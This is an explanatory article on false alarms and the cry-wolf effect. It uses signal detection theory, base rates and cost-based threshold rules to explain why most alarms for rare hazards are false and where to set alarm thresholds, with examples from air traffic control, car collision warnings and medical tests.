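# False alarms, the cry-wolf effect and the choice of alarm thresholds

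## How an alarm system can be right or wrong

In one of Aesop's fables, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" for fun, and the villagers run to help him but find no wolf. When a wolf does come, the boy shouts again, but nobody comes, and the wolf eats the sheep.

The cry-wolf effect, named after this story, is a slower or less frequent response to alarms because earlier ones were false. It is a concern wherever devices or forecasters monitor for rare dangers, as with smoke detectors, hospital monitors, tornado warnings and software that detects attacks on computer networks. Most false alarms in these systems come from imperfect measurements, which can briefly make a harmless case look dangerous, rather than from pranks. A designer can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the system will then miss some real dangers. Choosing an alarm threshold means deciding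 how much evidence to require. That decision depends partly on the detector's statistics and partly on how people respond to the alarm.

### The four outcomes

An alarm is a rule that turns a noisy measurement into one of two outputs, "sound" or "stay silent". The measurement can be almost anything. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the measurement and 10 is the threshold. The logic is the same whether a person or a circuit applies the rule.

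A simple alarm from a laboratory will serve as the running example. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, built it for an experiment on how people respond to unreliable alarms. In their simulated chemical plant a control system checks containers of finished product, and a red light comes on when the system classes the molecular weight as too high. Otherwise the light is green. The experimenters fixed the alarm's hit rate at 0.8 and its false alarm rate at 0.4. Suppose that 1,000 containers pass through and that 100 of them are faulty:

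| | Red light | Green light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty container | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Good container | 360 false alarms | 540 correct rejections | 900 |

The hit rate is the share of real hazards for which the alarm sounds, here 80 out of 100. Doctors call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases for which the alarm sounds, here 360 out of 900. The miss rate (0.2) is one minus the hit rate, and the correct rejection rate (0.6) is one minus the false alarm rate, so the four cells yield only two independent rates, as Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory*.

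The hit rate and the false-alarm rate mean little without each other. Wixted imagines a memory test in which people see 25 faces, all of them seen before, and say whether they recognise each one. Someone with total amnesia who answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score. An alarm that never stops ringing likewise has a hit rate of 1.

### Two curves and a line

Signal detection theory explains where the two rates come from. According to Wixted, its modern form emerged in the early 1950s from statistics and psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. The standard source is a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

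The theory can be drawn as a graph with the strength of the evidence on the horizontal axis. Harmless cases mostly give weak evidence, but noise spreads their readings into a bell curve. Hazards give a second bell curve further to the right. Unless the detector is perfect, the two curves overlap, and a reading in the overlap could have come from either kind of case. The threshold is a vertical line, and the alarm sounds for every reading to the right of it. The hit rate is the fraction of the hazard curve to the right of the line, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of the harmless curve to the right of it.

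Two separate things therefore determine how an alarm performs. One is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. This is the discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". At a d' of 0 the detector cannot tell hazards from harmless cases at all. The other is the position of the line. Researchers often describe it with a number c, the distance from the line to the point midway between the two peaks. A negative c means that the line lies to the left of the midpoint, so that the alarm sounds readily. If both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, both numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

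d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area under the curve to its left.

The laboratory alarm sounds for 40% of good containers and 80% of faulty ones. On a bell curve, 40% of the area lies to the right of the point 0.2533 standard deviations above the mean, so if the peak of the harmless curve is at zero, the threshold is at 0.2533. The 80% rate puts the same threshold 0.8416 standard deviations below the peak of the hazard curve. Adding the two distances puts the peaks 1.0949 apart, which gives the d' of 1.09 that Manzey and colleagues report and makes the alarm a mediocre detector. The midpoint between the peaks is at 0.5475. The threshold is 0.2942 below it, which gives a c of −0.29 and means that the threshold is fairly low.

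Separating the two quantities matters because a change in either can look like a change in the other. Wixted compares two people on a memory test that mixes old faces with new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old ones. For the second, the figures are 98% and 50%. The first person gets more answers right, 84% against 74%, yet both have a d' of 2.0. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says "yes" more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold rather than a loss of ability to see faults, and remedies that work for one problem would fail for the other.

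### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

If the threshold moves left while the curves stay fixed, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The table gives six points on the ROC curve of a detector as good as the laboratory alarm, assuming bell curves of equal width.

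| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless mean) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1.23 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| −0.50 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 (the alarm as built) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 (the midpoint) | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Moving the threshold can cut the false alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.01, but the alarm will then miss 89 of every 100 faulty containers. Catching 99% of the faults means accepting false alarms on 89% of the good containers. No row in the table has both more hits and fewer false alarms than another. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the only way to raise the hit rate while cutting false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the curves, which means a better sensor, more data or a better way of combining them. To keep the hit rate at 0.8 with a false alarm rate of 0.01, the detector would need a d' of about 3.17, nearly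 three times its current value.

As the threshold is lowered, each further rise in the false alarm rate adds less to the hit rate. The slope of the ROC curve measures this trade-off. At any threshold, the slope equals the height of the hazard curve divided by the height of the harmless curve, a ratio that Stanislaw and Todorov call β. For the alarm as built, β is 0.72, so accepting one more percentage point of false alarm rate adds 0.72 points to the hit rate. At the strictest threshold in the table, the same increase adds about seven points.

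All of this assumes two normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width part "particularly suspect", and one pair of rates is not enough to test it. If the widths differ, the calculated d' changes with the threshold even though the detector stays the same. A common substitute is the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one and does not assume a particular shape for the two distributions. The area is the probability that the detector, given one hazard and one harmless case, ranks the hazard higher. For the laboratory alarm, it is about 0.78 if the curves are normal and equally wide. Wixted notes that machine-learning researchers now also use the ROC curve and its area to assess classifiers.

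The mathematics of signal detection applies to machines as well as people. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, list among the theory's advantages that one scale can describe a human, a machine or the two together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made an early and influential application to alarms, with factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms in mind. In such places an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who may then look at the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Sorkin and Woods modelled the pair as a single detection system whose two members watch noisy and partly correlated channels. Designers usually picked the threshold that gave the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, but in the model that setting did not give the best performance for machine and operator together.

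### False alarms and nuisance alarms

In signal detection theory, a hazard is either present or absent, but real alarms often go off for something in between. The *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide to air traffic control alarms, distinguishes a true false alarm, where the condition that should trigger the alarm never occurred, from a nuisance alarm, where the condition did occur but nobody needed to act. A nuisance alarm can occur when two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways point straight at each other for a few seconds. The software projects their current paths forward, predicts a collision and alerts the controller. The calculation is correct, but both aircraft are going to keep turning. A nuisance alarm can also occur when a controller has already seen a conflict and planned a way out, because the software cannot register the plan.

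Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a 2008 estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route between airports needed no intervention. In the airspace around airports, the shares were 44% and 61%.

Better sensors will not eliminate nuisance alarms, because a warning also depends on a prediction of what happens next. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, gives the example of collision warnings in cars. When a car in a bend briefly points at an object beside the road, a simple system warns of a crash that would not have happened. Some of these warnings would remain even if the system measured the surroundings perfectly. The alarm threshold determines how much time and distance the driver has to stop. Jones calculates that at 60 miles an hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 284 feet to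 stop short of an obstacle, while one who takes 3 seconds needs about 420. Warning early enough for the slower driver leaves more time for the situation to resolve itself, so more warnings turn out to be unnecessary. Jones plots the probability of a successful alert against that of an unnecessary one in a "system operating characteristic curve", which is similar to an ROC curve but accounts for the driver's reactions as well as the sensor.

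The boundary between false and nuisance alarms is not firm. According to OpenAnesthesia's *clinical alarms and alarm fatigue*, medical usage counts an alarm as false if interference sets it off (an electric surgical tool can disturb the heart trace, for instance) or if the threshold is overly conservative. An air traffic engineer might well call the second kind a nuisance alarm. Whether a nuisance alarm counts as a hit or a false alarm in the table of outcomes depends on how the analyst defines the hazard. The alert on the parallel approach is a hit if the hazard is "two aircraft on converging paths", but a false alarm if it is "two aircraft that will collide unless someone acts". Published rates are therefore comparable only where they use the same definitions of false alarm and hazard.

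The US Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness rule for cockpit alerts (FAA, 2022) requires a design that minimises the effects of "false and nuisance alerts". The agency's guidance to manufacturers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (FAA, 2010), explains that frequent alerts of either kind add to the crew's workload and lower its confidence in the system, and the crew may then ignore a real alert.

### False alarm rate and false alarm ratio

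A second confusion is between two similar terms. The false alarm *rate* is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, while the false alarm *ratio* is the share of alarms that are false. In the example of the 1,000 containers, the rate is 360 out of 900, or 0.40, and the ratio is 360 out of 440, or 0.82. One minus the ratio is the positive predictive value, the probability that a hazard is present when the alarm sounds.

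"False alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio" are both abbreviated to FAR, and specialists mix them up. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, but this was the false alarm ratio, meaning that no tornado occurred for about three in four warnings. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), surveyed the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Outside meteorology, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), a study of analysts who watch for network attacks, also defines its "false alarm rate" as false alarms divided by all alarms. Some engineers use the phrase for the number of false alarms per hour or per day.

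This distinction matters to anyone who judges an alarm by one figure. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for weather forecasters, warns that a forecaster can keep the false alarm ratio low by deliberately forecasting the event too rarely, at the risk of more misses. For the containers, the strictest threshold in the earlier table would cut the ratio from 0.82 to about 0.45 but raise the number of misses from 20 to 89.

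The ratio can also change without any change to the alarm. If 500 of the 1,000 containers were faulty instead of 100, the same red light would give 400 hits and 200 false alarms. The false alarm rate would still be 0.40, but the ratio would be 0.33.

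## Why most alarms for rare hazards are false

When 500 of the 1,000 containers were faulty, two-thirds of the red lights were correct, but when only 100 were faulty, fewer than a fifth were. Most alarm systems are built to detect hazards much rarer than one case in ten, such as a bomb in a piece of air cargo or a collision in the next minute of driving. As a hazard becomes rarer, the number of hits falls in proportion, but the number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all cases were already harmless and any harmless case can set off the alarm.

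### From the two rates to the predictive value

Let p be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Among N cases, pN are hazards, and the alarm sounds for HpN of them. The other (1 − p)N cases are harmless, and the alarm sounds for F(1 − p)N of those. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the number of hits divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

PPV = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

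This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to use in the form of odds. Dividing the hits by the false alarms gives

odds of a hazard after the alarm = odds before it × H / F

For the containers, a base rate of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. The hit rate of 0.8 is twice the false alarm rate of 0.4, so a red light doubles the odds to 2 to 9. That is a probability of 2 in 11, or 18%, the same as 80 hits out of 440 alarms. Using odds separates the detector's performance (H/F) from how common the hazard is (the odds before the alarm).

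A far better detector might have a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Its alarm multiplies the odds that the hazard is present by 99. The table shows its results in a million cases as the hazard becomes rarer.

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 99.9999% |
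| 1 in a million | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.999999% |

The detector is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1 in 100, about half of its alarms are false, and at 1 in a million it gives about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

As a rule of thumb, the formula implies that most alarms are false once the hazard is rarer than the false alarm rate. A higher hit rate hardly helps. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% increases the PPV from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 50%.

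The last column of the table is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that no hazard is present when the alarm is silent:

NPV = (1 − F)(1 − p) / [(1 − F)(1 − p) + (1 − H)p]

When hazards are rare, p is tiny, so the second term in the denominator is close to zero and the NPV is close to 1. This high NPV mostly reflects the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an alarm with a dead battery has an NPV of 99.9%, and the mediocre laboratory alarm would reach 99.97%. A fairer measure is how much silence lowers the odds of a hazard. Silence from the dead alarm leaves the odds unchanged, while silence from the laboratory alarm divides them by 3 and silence from the 99% detector divides them by 99.

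The maker and the user of an alarm can reach opposite opinions of it because they look at different measures. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, wrote for managers of US defence and homeland security programmes who faced this disagreement. Her example is an imaginary air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a threat. It catches 90 of the threats and sounds for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer sees a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% and is pleased. The operator opens 590 items, finds a threat in 90 of them, a PPV of 15%, and correctly complains that most of the alarms are false. Cazares argues that a manager should not reject such a scanner for its PPV alone, since even a strong detector has a low PPV when threats are rare.

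### Better sensors and stricter thresholds

Building a more discriminating detector and requiring stronger evidence before it sounds is often not enough to make most alarms true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) started from this observation in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, a laboratory study of how fast people respond to warnings. They wrote that few warnings are true, even with "very sensitive detectors operating at very strict thresholds", because the danger is usually very improbable beforehand.

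The bell curves of signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much a stricter threshold helps. A detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a d' of 4.65, against 1.09 for the laboratory alarm. If its designer raises the threshold until the false alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the hit rate falls to 82%. For a hazard with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the PPV rises from 1% to 45%, a large gain for 17 more misses per 100 hazards. For a hazard with a base rate of 1 in a million, the same change leaves the PPV below 1%. Raising it to 50% requires a threshold so high that the detector misses about 61% of the hazards. Even this estimate assumes that the curves follow the normal distribution almost five standard deviations from the mean, and few designers have enough data to check that.

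Sensors for collision warnings in cars improved quickly, but most of the alarms can still be false because crashes are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, accepted that engineers had cheap and reliable radars, sensors with little noise and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. Warning systems with high hit rates and low false alarm rates already existed. Their analysis showed that the probability of a collision, given an alarm, can still be quite low, because better radar does not change the low base rate of collisions.

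The probability appears to be very low for collision warnings in cars. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)* (Smith and Zhang, 2004), a review for a US government research programme, cites an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. It also gives early results from a field test of a forward collision warning system. The first 15 drivers received about 4 alerts per 100 miles, or 1.5 an hour, after engineers had worked hard to remove unnecessary ones.

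Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get 480 alerts a year at that rate, or 12,000 alerts in the 25 years it takes to have one collision. If the system warned of that collision, its PPV for collisions would be 1 in 12,000. A design guideline that Smith and Zhang cite recommends fewer than one nuisance alert a week. A system that produced exactly one a week, just missing that target, would still produce about 1,300 nuisance alerts per collision.

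These figures understate how many alerts are useful, because a driver may also want a warning about a near miss. Smith and Zhang accept that near misses increase the number of warranted alerts, but they expect that a system giving more than one nuisance alert an hour would still produce several orders of magnitude more unwarranted alerts than warranted ones.

Some researchers recommend counting near misses as a remedy for false alarms, which amounts to choosing a more common hazard. *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems* (Zabyshny and Ragland, 2003) suggests that designers of traffic warnings should predict possible conflicts between vehicles, which are much more probable than collisions. This raises the PPV. But if the alarm sounds at the same moments as before, a crash is no more likely when it sounds, so the change helps only if a conflict is itself worth a warning.

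### False alarm ratios in air traffic control

Air traffic control alerts warn that two aircraft will come closer than the required separation, or that one will fly too low. Both events are much more common than a crash, yet most of the alerts are still unnecessary.

The most extreme count is in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), a Cranfield University study of short-term conflict alerts. These alerts are the last automatic warning to a controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation. A control system for West African upper airspace produced 315 of them from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked each one against the recorded aircraft positions and judged 313 false. The false alarm ratio was therefore 99.4% (the paper gives both 99.9% and 99.99%), and the PPV was 0.6%.

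Most of these false alarms, 258 in all, came from a fault that engineers can repair rather than from the base-rate effect. In 229 of the alerts there was only one aircraft. The system combines radar with position reports that aircraft broadcast, and when the two sources did not line up, it displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. In the other 29 alerts there was no aircraft at either position.

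The remaining 57 alerts did involve two aircraft, but 55 of those pairs had enough separation. Diack and colleagues trace these false alerts mainly to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace. Even without the phantom aircraft, the false alarm ratio would have been 96%. With only two real conflicts in eleven months, almost any source of error would produce more false alerts than real ones.

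The US estimates measure something different, which is how many alerts needed no intervention. They come from *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008). The same team had described its method in detail in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration. They matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with recordings of the controllers' radio traffic and looked for any message that addressed the situation. They counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller sent no such message and no loss of separation or similar error followed.

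That rule leaves out alerts that came too late to be of use. When controllers did respond, about two thirds of the aircraft involved had received the response before the alert sounded. Adding these redundant alerts gives the team's higher estimates:

| Alert | No response from the controller | Unnecessary or redundant (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 62% | 87% |
| Low-altitude warning, en route | 91% | 97% |
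| Conflict alert, near airports | 44% | 81% |
| Low-altitude warning, near airports | 61% | 87% |

Allendoerfer and colleagues stress that most of the alerts were valid by the algorithm's own rules, so none of these percentages is strictly a false alarm ratio. They reserve "false alert" for alerts about phantom aircraft, the kind that dominated the West African count. Radio silence also doesn't prove that an alert was useless. The controller may have looked at the screen because of the alert and correctly decided to wait, or may not have noticed it at all. The 91% is based on only 46 warnings, and many of the aircraft in that group were on military or training flights whose paths the controllers had agreed to in advance.

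The larger sample from which the team drew its recordings held 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings, none of which ended in an official error or deviation. Some would have if controllers had not acted, but the data cannot show how many.

### What counts as one case

The base rate and the false alarm rate in the PPV formula both depend on what the analyst counts as a case. For a suitcase scanner, a case is obviously a suitcase, but a car's collision warning runs continuously, so a case could be a trip, an hour or a second. Someone who monitors written messages could count messages, conversations or senders.

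The same system can look good or bad depending on the unit of time used to calculate its false-alarm rate. The car system in the field test gave 1.5 false alarms an hour, which a manufacturer could truthfully advertise as a false alarm in 2.5% of harmless minutes or in 0.04% of harmless seconds.

The PPV does not change, provided that the analyst uses the same unit throughout. At the average speed in the field test, 25 years of driving come to about 8,000 hours, which is 480,000 minutes or 28.8 million seconds. Going from minutes to seconds makes the false alarm rate 60 times lower and the collision 60 times rarer per case, and the two changes cancel. Either way there is one collision per 12,000 alerts. (The cancellation is exact only if each collision belongs to a single case and the false alarms do not come in bursts.)

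Mixing units of time makes the PPV badly wrong. An analyst who combined a false alarm rate per second with a base rate per hour of 1 in 8,000 would calculate a PPV of 23%, when the true figure is 0.008%.

Some detectors have no natural unit for calculating a false alarm rate. Cazares describes a vehicle that drives ahead of a convoy and searches the road for buried bombs. An analyst can count the false alarms, but must divide the road into sections to count the places where no bomb was buried and no alarm sounded. If the detector gives one false alarm per kilometre, its false alarm rate is 1% with 10-metre sections, 0.1% with 1-metre sections and 0.001% with 1-centimetre sections. Cazares recommends reporting the number of false alarms per hour or per metre instead. Analysts can use that number directly to calculate the share of alarms that are real. With one bomb per 100 kilometres and one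 false alarm per kilometre, about one alarm in a hundred is real.

### Balanced tests flatter the alarm

Developers seldom test a detector at the base rate found in use. To observe 100 hazards at a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have to run a million cases. Testing 100 hazards and 100 harmless cases is much easier, and it is fine as long as nobody assumes the PPV will be the same in use.

Suppose the cargo scanner goes through such a test and sounds for 90 of the 100 threats and 5 of the 100 harmless items. Then 95% of its alarms are right. At the base rate in Cazares's example, about 1 in 100, 15% would be right. If one item in a million contained a bomb, about one alarm in 56,000 would be right. The test also understates the NPV, at 90%, because half the items in it are threats.

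Cazares's remedy is to take only the hit rate and the false alarm rate from the balanced test, and calculate the PPV with a base rate estimated for real use. This is correct, but it relies on two things that a small test cannot provide.

Predicting what share of a detector's alarms will be true, its positive predictive value (PPV), requires a precise false alarm rate when the hazard is rare. A detector that sounds for 1 of 100 harmless test items has an estimated false alarm rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With a hit rate of 99% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the PPV could be anywhere from 2% to 80%. Most of the effort in testing detectors for rare hazards should therefore go into harmless cases, which are easier to collect than hazardous ones.

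The test also needs a realistic set of harmless cases. The calculation assumes that the two rates measured in the test will hold in the field, and they won't if the test items are tidier than the real ones. A test of the West African conflict alert with clean, perfectly aligned tracks would have missed the cause of four out of five false alarms.

### Good operators make alarms less trustworthy

In a factory, a cockpit or a control room, the base rate of hazards depends partly on the person who receives the alarm. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, point out that skilled operators prevent more of the events that should trigger a warning. This leaves fewer real hazards for the alarm to detect, while false alarms continue as before, so the predictive value of each warning falls. Meyer and Bitan showed the effect for yes-or-no warnings, then demonstrated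 it in an experiment in which people controlled a simulated process.

Two crews with the same 99% detector can have very different shares of real alarms. If the first crew lets a dangerous fault develop in 1 hour out of 100, half of its alarms are real. If the second crew catches nine tenths of these faults early, so that one develops in 1 hour out of 1,000, only 9% of its alarms are real. A manager who compared the two records might wrongly conclude that the second crew's detector needs repair.

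A PPV measured with one group of operators may therefore not hold for another group, or for the same group after training. A low PPV is also weak evidence of a bad detector unless the hit rate and the false alarm rate are known. The American air traffic figures probably partly reflect this effect. Controllers constantly look for conflicts and resolve many long before an alert is due, which removes true alerts from the record and leaves the unnecessary ones.

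## Where to set the threshold if every alarm is obeyed

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each does. For an operator who obeys every alarm, the best threshold follows from those harms, the base rate and the two bell curves. A low positive predictive value therefore does not by itself mean that the threshold is too low.

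### The rule

Among all the cases that give a particular detector reading, some are hazards and the rest are harmless. The operator cannot tell them apart and must act in all of them or in none. Acting brings a gain G for each hazard, the difference in outcome between a hit and a miss, and a loss K for each harmless case, the difference in outcome between a false alarm and a correct rejection. The alarm should sound at this reading if the total gain exceeds the total loss.

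With a base rate of p, the number of hazards at the reading is proportional to p times the height of the hazard curve there. The number of harmless cases is proportional to 1 − p times the height of the harmless curve. The alarm should therefore sound when

height of hazard curve / height of harmless curve > (1 − p)/p × K/G

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which equals β at the threshold. On the right, (1 − p)/p is the odds against the hazard. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals.

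Gains and losses can be measured in years of life instead of money, as in a worked example in the National Academies' *Appendix D*. In that example, a patient gains 0.5 years from early detection of a slow-growing cancer and loses 0.05 years from a false positive, so K/G is 0.1. If one patient in 100 had the cancer, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of 9.9.

Weather forecasters use a simpler version of the rule. Protective action costs C whether or not a storm comes, and it prevents a loss L if one does. If the storm has probability P, doing nothing has an expected cost of P × L, so acting is cheaper when P is greater than C/L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this cost-loss ratio to Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, so C/L is $60/$600, or 0.1. The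 boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his alarms could then be false.

The two versions are equivalent. A false alarm costs C, so K = C. A hit also costs C but prevents a loss of L, so G = L − C. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds of the hazard gives the odds after the evidence, and under the first rule one acts when these exceed C/(L − C). Odds of C to L − C are the same as a probability of C/L.

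People with different cost-loss ratios need different thresholds. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise a weather forecast user with a ratio of 0.1 to act when the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. Someone whose precautions cost half the possible loss should wait for a probability of 0.5. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a plain warning instead of a probability has assumed a ratio for everyone.

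### Rare hazards and costly misses

The alarm should require stronger evidence when the hazard is rarer, because the odds against it are larger. The threshold should be lower if a miss does more harm relative to a false alarm, since this makes K/G smaller.

Suppose that a detector has a d' of 3, that one case in 1,000 is a hazard and that C/L is 0.01. The odds against a hazard are 999 to 1 and K/G is 1/99, so the best likelihood-ratio threshold is 999/99, or about 10. For bell curves of equal width, a likelihood ratio of β lies at a distance of

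ln(β)/d' + d'/2

standard deviations above the harmless mean. Here that is 0.77 + 1.5 = 2.27.

The table shows the results for a million cases, of which 1,000 are hazards. Each alarm adds a loss of 1 unit because the operator acts on it, and each miss adds a loss of 100.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless mean) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
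| 0.67 | 990 | 10 | 250,000 | 0.4% | 252,000 |
| 1.50 (the midpoint) | 933 | 67 | 66,700 | 1.4% | 74,400 |
| 2.00 | 841 | 159 | 22,700 | 3.6% | 39,400 |
| **2.27 (the best)** | **767** | **233** | **11,600** | **6%** | **35,600** |
| 2.50 | 691 | 309 | 6,200 | 10% | 37,700 |
| 3.39 | 348 | 652 | 350 | 50% | 65,900 |
| No alarm | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 100,000 |

At the best threshold the hit rate is about 77%, the false alarm rate is about 1.2% and 94% of the alarms are false. Raising the threshold until half of the alarms were true would increase the total cost by 85%, because the detector would miss 419 more hazards.

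The operator should obey these alarms even knowing that 94% are false. According to Manzey and colleagues, the rational policy for someone who sees only a red or green light is to obey every alarm if the PPV is above a criterion set by the costs, and otherwise to obey none. Here the criterion, C/L, is 1% and the PPV is 6%. The PPV is higher because it is an average over all alarms, including readings stronger than the threshold. A reading exactly at the threshold has a 1% chance of being a hazard, and stronger readings have a higher chance.

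The total cost changes slowly near the best threshold. At any threshold between 2.0 and 2.5, it is at most 11% above the minimum, so a designer can misjudge C/L by a factor of two in either direction without raising the total cost much.

Leaving out the costs or the base rate altogether does far more harm. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues describe simpler rules that do this in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. One maximises the share of correct decisions, as if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. In the example, it puts the threshold at 3.80, where the detector catches only 21% of hazards. Another, named after the mathematician Laplace, uses only the payoffs, as if hazards and harmless cases were equally likely. It puts the threshold at −0.03, where the alarm sounds for 51% of harmless cases.

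Philosophers of science similarly debate how much evidence a scientist should require before accepting a claim when mistakes could do harm. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to argue that the answer depends on the base rate as well as the harm from mistakes.

### Thresholds in high-stakes diagnosis

By 1992, the formula was almost forty years old. Yet Swets complained that year, in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. The article's two examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections for cracks in aircraft. Swets and colleagues reviewed the data on both again in 2000.

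Three widely used HIV tests had thresholds at likelihood ratios of 0.40, 1.15 and 1.20, and the manufacturers seem to have published no reasons for them. The first and last discriminated equally well, but the first caught 95% of infections with a false alarm rate of 17%, while the last caught 92% with a false alarm rate of 5%.

The manufacturers had chosen these thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. They kept the same thresholds when clinics began to diagnose people, although a false alarm now meant further tests for a healthy person. The base rate of infection also varied, from an estimated 30 per 100,000 low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, this difference would move the best likelihood-ratio threshold from about 3,000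 to nearly 1.

Used in reverse, the formula shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify an existing threshold. Among the low-risk donors, a threshold of 0.40 is right if missing an infection is about 8,300 times as bad as a false alarm. At the methadone clinics, it is right if a miss is only three times as bad. The first ratio may be reasonable for a pint of blood that would infect a patient, but no single ratio can justify the same threshold in both places.

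Inspectors checking aircraft for cracks had no common threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. The technicians' false alarm rates ran from zero to nearly 100%, a wider range than their differences in skill alone would produce. Swets and colleagues add that the right threshold is not obvious even in principle. A missed crack can kill people while a false alarm wastes money, which favours a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can produce an unworkable number of false alarms.

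Designers usually resolve this conflict by setting a low threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) write in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that designers follow a "fail-safe approach" and try to minimise misses, which makes most alarm systems prone to false alarms. Buyers encourage this choice. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and did not mention the false alarm rate.

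When hazards are rare, the best threshold can be high even if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the worked example a miss is 99 times as bad, but harmless cases outnumber hazards by 999 to 1, so the best threshold lies well above the midpoint between the curves. A buyer who insisted on a 99% hit rate would get the first row of the table, where the total harm from misses and false alarms is two and a half times what it would be with no alarm.

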